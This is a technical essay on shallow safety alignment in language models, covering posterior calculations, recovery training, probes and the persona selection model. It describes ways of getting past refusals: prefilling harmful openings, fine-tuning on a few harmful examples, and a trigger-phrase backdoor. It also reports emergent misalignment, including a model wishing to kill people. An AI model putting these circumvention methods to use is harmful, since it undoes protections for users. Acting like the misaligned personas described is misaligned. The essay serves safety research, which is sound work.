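A model can begin its refusal of almost any harmful request with the same words, which makes that opening easy to learn. When Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 different harmful requests in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, 96% of its refusals began "I cannot fulfill". They point out that refusal openings earn a high reward whatever the request, so the model does not need a separate way of refusing each one.

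### What the posterior does after a harmful opening

Shallow alignment gives little protection once a reply is past its opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases when its reply was started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it was started with the first 40.

The exact posterior follows the same rule after an opening as it does for whole replies, because conditioning on an opening just discards the replies that begin differently:

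π∗(rest | opening) ∝ π₀(rest | opening) · exp(r(opening + rest)/β).

Suppose that after a harmful opening the base model turns back and declines 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that turning back has a reward 1 higher than carrying on, and that β = 0.2, as in the earlier worked example. The reward gap divided by β is then 5. Multiplying the base model's odds by exp(5), or 148.4, gives about 1.5 to 1, so the posterior probability of turning back is about 60%. With β = 0.1 it would be more than 99%.

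The formula adds the same 5 to the log-odds of turning back wherever in the reply the choice comes, so it doesn't predict shallowness. If the whole choice fell on a single token, the posterior would diverge from the base model by 2.1 nats at that token, even deep inside a harmful answer. In the earlier example, its divergence over all three possible replies was only 1.11 nats.

The 60% depends on the base model's 1% chance of recovering. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the same reward gap would raise it to only about 1.5%, and even the exact posterior would look shallow. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the same kind of log-odds shift for a training objective that rewards recovery at every position. The reward needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the base model's chance of recovering, and Young warns that it may become impractically large deep into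 a harmful text.

The calculation also assumes that the reward still depends on what the model writes next. Young's main theorem covers the case where it doesn't. If the first few tokens determine whether a reply counts as harmful, later tokens cannot change the reward. The reward gap is then zero, the posterior continues the reply exactly as the base model would, and the reward contributes no gradient at later positions. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to standard objectives and that better optimisation would not fix it.

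That conclusion depends on its premise. Most people would consider a reply harmless if it opens agreeably and then declines, so an accurate reward would favour declining even after an agreeable opening. A real reward model may be less accurate. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the signal distinguishing preferred replies from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens. If a reward model's score depends mainly on the opening, the posterior will be shallow too, but because of the reward rather than Bayesian updating.

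### Why training misses the recoveries

Training can fail to teach a model to recover from a harmful opening, even when the reward favours recovery, because such openings hardly ever occur in training. Qi and colleagues note that people who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal nearly every time has almost no chance to earn a reward for recovering from any other opening.

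A model's behaviour after a harmful opening has little effect on the objective J when such openings are rare. With the numbers above and β = 0.2, a model that continues like the base scores 0.01 on replies with a harmful opening, since it turns back 1% of the time and incurs no penalty. The posterior scores 0.18. But if only one reply in 10,000 has such an opening, continuing like the base lowers J by about 0.00002 overall. Training can therefore achieve nearly the best possible score and still leave the model behaving like the base after a harmful opening.

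This casts doubt on a common explanation for shallowness. Gu and colleagues list the KL penalty as one cause, because it limits how much training changes the model. But if harmful openings are rare, the penalty for changing what follows them shrinks by the same factor as the reward for doing so. Rarity therefore weakens the training signal, but the optimum is still to turn back 60% of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO also have a problem with the refusals they do train on. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each successive token of a written refusal. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens. Because the base models could already predict much of the rest, the later tokens provided less training signal.

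Lyu and colleagues prove that gradients concentrate at the start of a reply if the base model is almost certain of every later token. They measured probabilities of only about 0.5, which they regard as support for a weaker version of the claim. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another explanation, that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction. Both explanations could be true, and neither has much to do with the anchor.

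### Training on recoveries

If the problem is that training never includes replies with harmful openings, the obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained the model to refuse from the start, and the other half they gave it up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal. They also included ordinary instructions, paired with answers the model gave before this training, to preserve its other behaviour.

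With the new examples, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the reply began with five harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with 40. The rate also fell under unusual sampling settings, which the new examples did not target, from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same benchmark. The model lost little usefulness, with its win rate in a standard comparison with an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

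So a few hundred examples taught the model something its original safety training had not, which is good evidence that the lack of such examples was a large part of the problem. But this was supervised fine-tuning without an anchor, so it doesn't test the 60% figure.

The new training also increased the divergence from the base model on later tokens. Young cautions against treating that alone as evidence that safety training reaches beyond the opening. A network uses the same weights at every position, so training on the opening can shift later predictions in ways unrelated to safety. The better measure is how often the model returns to refusing after it starts to comply, and later studies have used this to find the limits of recovery training.

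Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model with harmful openings of 25 to 100 tokens. Further training on ordinary refusals left the rate of harmful replies at 75% to 84%, while training on recoveries lowered it to between 4% and 21%. Recovery training helped less when the harmful text appeared partway through a reply that had begun as a refusal. In those cases, the model continued harmfully 18% to 34% of the time. Training on such cases reduced this to between 3% and 6%.

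Recovering from a long harmful passage is even harder. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The ordinary assistant refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases, while a version trained on recoveries refused in 47% to 61%, depending on the benchmark.

The posterior, by contrast, would treat any two points in a reply alike if the reward gap and the base model's chance of breaking off were the same at both. Some of the decline with length could reflect the prior, since a base model is presumably less likely to break off from a long harmful text than from a short one. But the gap that Lyu and colleagues closed by choosing different training examples looks more like a failure to generalise.

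### Harm stays readable deep into a reply

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues found strong evidence that a model that continues a harmful answer still represents the harm but doesn't act on it. They studied chat models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Partway through a reply, they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and trained a linear probe on the activations at that marker to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones.

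The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on conversations outside their training set. When used as an automatic stop, they caught nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. Probes on the last ordinary token of the reply did consistently worse.

Probe accuracy alone is weak evidence about safety training, because a model could well learn to tell harmful text from harmless text in pretraining, and no base model was tested for comparison with these fine-tuned ones. The models' replies after the marker are stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4, an assistant from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. With the marker inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

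The model therefore had the information and could use it to refuse, but mostly didn't in the middle of a reply. This fits shallow alignment fairly well. In training, refusals come right after the marker that opens a turn, so inserting another marker puts the model back in the situation where it learned to refuse.

The marker worked less well on models with weaker safety training. On a DeepSeek model it produced fewer refusals, although the probe still identified nearly all the harmful answers. Evidently, a model that can recognise harm may still not refuse, even when it gets a fresh start.

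### Shallowness in the models of 2026

Much of this evidence comes from old models. Even Lyu and colleagues, writing in June 2026, worked mainly with Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. The most recent assistants that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2025. On one benchmark, gpt-oss refused less than 10% of the time after 25 tokens of a harmful answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing somewhat further into the answer. Shallow refusal thus persisted in models much newer than those in which Qi and colleagues described it, though its depth varied.

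*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep alignment an open challenge. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue that disguised harmful requests succeed because models refuse with little reasoning about the request. But no one seems to have published a token-by-token comparison of a 2026 frontier model and its own base, and outsiders cannot make one when the developer keeps the base model private.

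Newer models may show a different pattern. Many of them reason at length before they answer, so their first words no longer settle whether they will refuse. Developers can also reward more than the opening. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models with separate rewards for spotting harmful intent, for keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, and for making the two consistent. With such rewards, a good opening does not guarantee a good score, and Young's premise no longer holds.

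Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, published in October. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent and write down a decision to comply or refuse before replying. They then compared each trained model with the same model under the same instructions before this training. The divergence was spread over the length of the assessment rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. It peaked near the usual position of the decision and then faded.

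The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the measurement shows what the new training added, not how far the result is from a pretrained base. The text Ma and colleagues used was also an ordinary reply, with no assessment or decision in it. The peak therefore matches the decision only in token position.

Their interventions are easier to interpret. When they inserted a decision to refuse, even the models without the new training gave safe replies every time, much as the base models did in 2024 when given a refusal opening. When they inserted a decision to comply, the models without the new training mostly gave harmful replies, but the models with it remained far safer, so the training had changed the replies as well as the decision that comes before them.

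The protection was still limited in depth. Ma and colleagues inserted a decision to refuse, followed by the beginning of a harmful answer. In the models without the new training, a handful of harmful tokens removed most of the safety the decision had provided. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually as the harmful passage grew longer, while the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than before training. Ma and colleagues call the defence "shallow by construction". Training had moved the decisive tokens later in the output.

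## How further fine-tuning undoes refusals, and whether that is a return to the base model

Qi and colleagues undid almost all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals with six gradient steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

When further fine-tuning quickly removes a model's refusals, it may be stripping away a thin layer of training and exposing the base model underneath. This is possible if fine-tuning only reweights behaviours the base model already had. The model should then come to resemble the base in other respects too, and stop changing once it does. Alternatively, the model could end up behaving unlike both the base model and the assistant. A third possibility is that the model is just learning from new evidence, in which case the new data determine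 where it ends up, and training should work about as quickly in any direction. Because this third explanation is about why a model changes, it could also be true of a model that happens to end up near its base.

### The six-step run in log-odds

Converting the rates to log-odds gives the distances between the models on the scale that a Bayesian update adds to.

| Model | Harmful replies | Log-odds |
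|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 68.6% | +0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat before the run | 1.5% | −4.18 |
| After 2 steps | 22.4% | −1.24 |
| After 4 steps | 76.4% | +1.17 |
| After 6 steps | 87.9% | +1.98 |

Returning to the base model's rate of harmful replies required a log-odds change of 5.0, and the run produced a change of 6.2. The rate passed the base model's within four steps, and after six the odds of a harmful reply were 3.3 times the base model's. Full-length runs on the same data averaged 88.9% harmful replies, so the rate levelled off above the base model's.

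However, the test conditions may not match. Both rates come from the same 330 requests, with the same judge and default sampling settings. But the untouched chat model gave no harmful replies when Qi and colleagues tested it alongside the base model, and 1.5% in the fine-tuning experiments. Zero harmful replies to 330 requests is compatible with any log-odds below about −4.7, so something in the second set-up may have raised the chat model's log-odds of a harmful reply by half a nat or by much more. If it would have raised the base model's log-odds by 1.2 nats, fine-tuning did not overshoot the base model.

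The same training did not make Gemma's chat model overshoot its base. It reached 81.6%, slightly below the base's 85.4%. The base models' remaining replies are also probably not all refusals, since some may just fail to answer the request. A chat model that has stopped refusing but still answers questions could therefore easily overshoot its base without having returned to it.

Another run gives clearer evidence that fine-tuning can produce behaviour the base model lacked. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a meaningless trigger phrase. The model then gave harmful replies to 90.9% of requests with the phrase and 7.6% of requests without it, a difference of 4.8 in log-odds. The base model is very unlikely to have responded to the phrase this way, so the behaviour must have come from the new data.

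### Harmless training data

Fine-tuning on harmless data has a less predictable effect. In the same study, training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies to 23.4%, and training on database queries raised it to 15.4%. Training on school mathematics problems raised it only to 3.3%, and none of the three datasets raised Gemma's rate above 3%.

Most of the damage came in the first ten of more than 600 steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that the chat model had learned to open ordinary replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples went straight to the answer. This mismatch produced large gradients on the first few tokens, which also determine whether the model refuses. When the team increased the step size gradually over the first ten steps, the rates of harmful responses stayed below 4%. This made no difference with harmful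 examples, where the rate was 89.4%. Much of the harm from harmless data was therefore a side effect of large early updates, while the model learned to comply from the harmful answers.

Newer models have the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two assistants on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers. When the training updated every weight, harmful replies rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, the rates after 100 examples were 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen. After 5,000 examples, they reached 44.8% and 9.1%.

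The largest survey so far is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026). It covers 138 versions of eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the kind of data, even with the number of examples held at 1,600. In the LoRA runs on the seven main models, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals all 21 times. Mathematics and medical questions did so in only one of the seven.

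Cao and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the activations of each original assistant and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last token before the reply, where the model computes its first word, the separation had shrunk. A typical model whose refusals had weakened kept 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% for one whose refusals had not. The requests that a model now answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

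The probes were weaker on requests from other sources, where fine-tuning also removed some of the separation at the request. A control probe for the length of the request also lost accuracy just before the reply, so fine-tuning disturbs that position in general. But the loss of accuracy for harmfulness followed the loss of refusals much more closely than the loss for length did.

Guo and colleagues found something similar by decoding the intermediate layers into words. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. The researchers also copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. That result is less informative than it looks, because the final layer's activation almost completely determines the next word.

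These results are good evidence against erasure, but they don't show whether the model is returning to its base. Earlier work cited by Cao and colleagues found that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so a model would keep that distinction whether it returned to its base or changed in some other way.

### Elasticity: the theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case for a return to the base model in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a small amount of fine-tuning after alignment training moves them back towards the distribution they formed in pretraining. They use "resistance" for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and "rebound" for an aligned model's quick return to that distribution when it is trained in the opposite direction to its alignment.

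The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a text to which the model gives probability p, so a token with probability 1/8 costs three bits, and a model that predicts its data better also compresses them better. Ji and colleagues treat training as the joint compression of several datasets by a model of limited size. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, cut the tree off at a depth that depends on the model's size, and average the datasets' probabilities in proportion to their volume:

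p(x) = Σᵢ |Dᵢ| · pᵢ(x) / Σᵢ |Dᵢ|.

The paper's theorem concerns a model that is pretrained, aligned on a much smaller dataset, and then fine-tuned on a small amount of further data. As the amount of further data grows, the model's compression of the alignment data changes faster than its compression of the pretraining data, by a factor on the order of the ratio of their sizes. With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data would change about 10,000 times as fast. The paper compares the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and stretches less under the same force.

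The theorem doesn't fully describe fine-tuning. It concerns a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas a developer who fine-tunes an assistant normally trains on D₃ alone, so the pretraining data can affect the result only through the starting weights. In the theorem, the fit to both older datasets also gets worse as D₃ grows, though much more slowly for the pretraining data, so the model moves away from both rather than returning to one of them.

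The asymmetry also does not follow from dataset size alone. If the datasets did not overlap at all, adding D₃ to the average would reduce the probability of every older text by the same factor, and the alignment data would lose probability no faster than the rest. The result therefore needs further assumptions about how probability is spread within each dataset. Ji and colleagues assume a Pareto distribution, in which a few items have much of the probability, and call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

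Finally, a theory based on volume has little to say about why 1,600 general instructions weaken refusals when 1,600 mathematics problems mostly do not.

### Elasticity: the experiments

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets, saving each model a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. They collected these snapshots' answers to new prompts, then trained earlier snapshots on later ones' answers (forward) and later snapshots on earlier ones' answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. They concluded that undoing alignment is easier than advancing it.

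But the two losses come from different texts. The loss of a model q on text written by a model p has two parts:

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable its text is, and only the KL term measures how far q has to move. Suppose the earlier snapshot's answers have an entropy of 0.15 and the later snapshot has a KL term of 0.03 on them, while the later snapshot's answers have an entropy of 0.20 and the earlier snapshot has a KL term of 0.01 on them. The backward loss is then 0.18 and the forward loss is 0.21, although the backward move is three times as far. The lower backward loss may therefore mean only that the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable answers. Subtracting each text's entropy from the loss would leave only the KL term. All the snapshots had also already been fine-tuned to some extent, so the experiment never used the base model itself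 as a target.

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with higher scores but ended with lower ones. Scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The team attributes the quick fall to rebound when a model is far from its pretrained distribution, and the levelling off to resistance when it is close. The initial fall was faster in larger models (comparing Qwen at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (comparing TinyLlama at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

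The fall would also slow down if the model were learning the negative examples and had nearly finished. The scores level off near those of the new data, which may or may not match the base model's. The reversed order could also have an ordinary explanation, since a model that has seen 10,000 safe answers may have learned to distinguish safe from unsafe answers more sharply, making it easier to switch from one to the other. Larger models often learn faster from any data, so they could also fall faster without a pull towards pretraining.

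The speed at which fine-tuning removes refusals is weak evidence of a pull back towards the base model. Suppose a Bayesian learner considers two hypotheses, that the assistant it should imitate gives harmful replies 68.6% of the time or that it gives them 1.5% of the time, and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 on the lower rate. Each harmful answer in the training data multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.686/0.015, or about 46, so after two such answers the higher rate is favoured by about 2 to 1. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but a learner with no pull towards its pretrained behaviour could also change very quickly.

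Other experiments do not consistently show the rebound pattern. Guo and colleagues gave some copies of each model extra safety training before the harmless fine-tuning. Llama then gave harmful replies 85.7% of the time if it had been trained on 256 safety examples, compared with 75.4% without the extra training, as rebound would predict. But with about 10,000 safety examples, the rate was only 59.6%. The recovery training described in the previous section also made Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals more durable. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the model that Qi and colleagues had trained on recoveries gave harmful replies 55.2% of the time instead of 88.9%. After fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries, it did so 2.1% of the time instead of 23.4%. So the kind of safety training matters, and more of it does not always make refusals easier to undo.

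### Measuring where the models end up

Measuring a fine-tuned model's distance from both the base model and the original assistant can test whether it has moved back towards the base. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* after training two assistants on 3,000 harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset. They chose the examples in three ways: those with the largest gradients, those with gradients near the median, and a random sample.

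| Assistant and training examples | KL divergence, pretrained model | KL divergence, original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In both models, fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients weakened refusals most and left the model closest to its base. This supports some movement towards the base model. But Llama stayed much closer to the original assistant than to its base in every case, even when its rate of harmful replies had risen from 3.2% to 15.1%. It therefore lost some refusals without coming near its base. Qwen ended up closer to its base than to the original assistant in two of the three cases.

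Even Qwen's result can be explained without a special tendency to return to the base model. People wrote the answers in the Dolly dataset, and training a model to imitate human writing may make it more like its base simply because the task resembles pretraining.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the assistant's weights back towards the pretrained ones. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They looked only at the 1,000 weights in each group that alignment had changed most. In the last layer of Qwen, the similarity was at most 0.28. For the largest gradients in Llama, it was 0.10 in one part of the last layer and slightly negative in another. In the middle layers of both models, it was close to zero. They call this preliminary support for elasticity, but similarities this low support it only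 weakly.

A model's general knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so a model returning to its base should keep it. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with 68.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It fell to 55.0% after the 100 harmless examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, where guessing would score 25%. After 5,000 examples, then, the model had not returned to its base, regardless of how often it refused. The LoRA runs mostly kept their knowledge (65.3% after 5,000 examples), so they are better candidates for a return.

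The best example of an apparent return comes from emergent misalignment, a related failure in which narrow training on bad data makes a model behave badly in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. One misaligned model had said, when asked for a wish, that it would like to kill people who were dangerous to it. The base model and the insecure-code model gave this answer similar probabilities, and the assistant gave it a much lower one. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their probability over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

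Giordani concludes that the bad behaviour had re-emerged from the base model. But agreement on a few continuations does not show that two models' distributions agree, and two models can give a sentence the same probability for different reasons. The erosion of safety training cannot be the whole explanation either, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same kind of broad misalignment in a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

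### Repairing the damage

Restoring an assistant's good behaviour can be very easy. If pretraining exerted a special pull, it should be harder than destroying that behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful replies back to 0% after the 100 harmless examples had broken the models, and that 50 safety examples were enough after 5,000 harmless ones. Even without training, starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

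Counting examples makes repair look easier than it is, because the repair data showed the model exactly what to do, while the damage was a side effect of unrelated data. Training on ten refusals could also teach a model to refuse too much. The repaired model's scores on tests of knowledge and reading mostly didn't drop, but those tests don't measure whether it now refuses harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repaired a misaligned model without training it on any refusals. They took a copy of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on correct code. After 35 steps, or a little over a hundred examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, and the remaining 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the insecure code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number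 of steps.

The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on correct code. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of misalignment. The comparison with lost refusals also needs care, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the two as related but distinct failures. Harmless data weakened the refusals of a safe model but restored the good behaviour of a misaligned one.

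Even so, a small amount of training can quickly move a model in either direction, as ordinary learning predicts but a special pull towards pretraining does not. A weaker version of elasticity could still be true, in which whatever a model learned last, from the least data, is easiest to undo. On that view, the training on insecure code was a small addition to both pretraining and assistant training, and undoing it restored the assistant's behaviour. The pretrained base would then have no special status, since a model could return to the behaviour of any earlier stage of its training.

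## Characters learned in pretraining that reappear after fine-tuning

Giordani attributed the violent wishes of the model trained on insecure code to a return of the base model's behaviour. More specifically, pretraining text contains many kinds of people, some of them malicious, and fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to answer as one of these characters. Fine-tuning would then be reweighting characters rather than single replies, which would explain why training on code changes a model's answers to questions unrelated to code.

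### The persona selection model

To predict the text of a novel, a speech or a forum argument, a network has to represent what the people in it want and how they talk. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, or personas. Fine-tuning then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in its dialogues with users. On this account, anyone who knew the Assistant's traits could predict most of the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

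The idea predates its name. Marks and colleagues do not claim it as their own, and credit Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, both in 2022, along with several later authors. One of these, nostalgebraist, argued in a 2025 essay that developers had never coherently defined the Assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing that the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character, and that models fill in the gaps with patterns from both phases of training.

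The theory allows for fine-tuning to teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, and for assistants to make mistakes that humans wouldn't. When a model with advanced mathematical skills states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limits, much as a character in a novel may give the wrong boiling point for water because the author doesn't know it. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any unhuman behaviour to a poor simulation of the character.

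The Bayesian version of the theory is easy to write down. Let c be a character, x a prompt and y a reply. A model that simulates characters gives

p(y|x) = Σ p(c) · p(y|x, c),

where the sum runs over the characters. After a training example (x, y), Bayes' theorem gives

p(c|x, y) ∝ p(c) · p(y|x, c).

The same p(c) appears for every prompt, so training on an example about code also changes the answers to questions about everything else. Marks and colleagues judge this literal reading, in which fine-tuning simply conditions the base model on new evidence, to be somewhat stronger than the findings support. They make a looser claim, that training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it.

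### Whether anything besides the Assistant has agency

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. They call one extreme the operating system view, in which the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. The other extreme is the shoggoth view, named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

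The router view falls between these. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users engaged. The network might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character holds each user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its characters cared about it.

The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuned models keep some of their base model's behaviour, but that fine-tuning also changes some predictions outside the Assistant's lines. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a code file, as a base model might. They saw no sign of a hidden agent with its own plans. In another test, a user announces a coin flip that will decide between a probability puzzle and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence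 with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

Fine-tuning that changed only the Assistant's character would not change how coins land in the user's text. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, which would make the result compatible with the operating system view. They also expect the case for the theory to weaken if developers do much more fine-tuning, because more training gives a network more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no character.

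### Emergent misalignment as an update

The best-known evidence for the theory is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained unrequested security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 preregistered questions.

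In the persona account, each insecure answer is evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters, with the prior probabilities and the chances of writing unrequested insecure code shown here.

| Character | Prior | Chance of insecure code | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.710 | 0.065 |
| Sarcastic | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
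| Malicious | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.181 | 0.834 |

Each example multiplies the odds of "malicious" against "helpful" by 50, which adds 3.9 to the log-odds. Two independent examples raise the log-odds from −5.3 to +2.5. If the malicious character gave harmful answers to 60% of questions unrelated to the examples, and the other two characters gave none, about half of the model's answers to such questions would now be harmful.

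The result depends heavily on which characters are on the list. Most insecure code on the internet presumably comes from people who mean no harm. Suppose we add a fourth character, a well-meaning but incompetent programmer who also writes insecure code half the time, and move 0.05 of the prior to it from "helpful". After two examples, this character has a probability of 0.89 and "malicious" only 0.09. Further examples would not change the 10 to 1 odds between them, because both write insecure code equally often. The theory could therefore also have explained a model that learned insecure code and stayed pleasant. For it to count as a prediction, the likelihoods must be estimated independently, for example from how often flaws like these appear in malicious and in careless code.

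Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with one obviously wrong version and one subtly wrong version. Both caused broad misalignment, the subtle version slightly more. The models trained on obviously wrong advice were more likely to give satirical or absurd answers, which the team didn't count as misaligned. Someone who gives cartoonishly bad advice is probably joking, while subtle errors look more like deceit. We would expect this difference if fine-tuning makes the model favour characters who would give the advice it was trained on, so the result makes that account more convincing.

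### Inoculation prompting

If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters are likely to write it. If the likelihood is 0.9 for each, the posterior equals the prior no matter how many examples follow. Marks and colleagues use this to explain inoculation prompting, in which a developer keeps the undesirable replies in the training data but changes the prompts to request them. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

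Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested inoculation on Qwen2.5-32B. Training on insecure code made 4.75% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, and inoculation reduced this to zero. They explain the effect through the training loss, which for each reply is minus the logarithm of its probability. The difference in loss between two characters is therefore the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. When nobody has requested the insecure code, becoming malicious lowers the loss by 3.9 nats per example in the three-character case. When the user has requested it, becoming malicious doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't push the model in that direction.

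For inoculation to work on a literal Bayesian learner, though, the likelihoods would have to match very closely. If the malicious character complied with the request 91% of the time and the helpful one 90%, each example would add only 0.011 to the log-odds, but fewer than 500 independent examples would make "malicious" more probable, and datasets are far larger than that. Inoculation seems more robust than exact updating would allow, probably because gradient descent hardly responds to such small differences.

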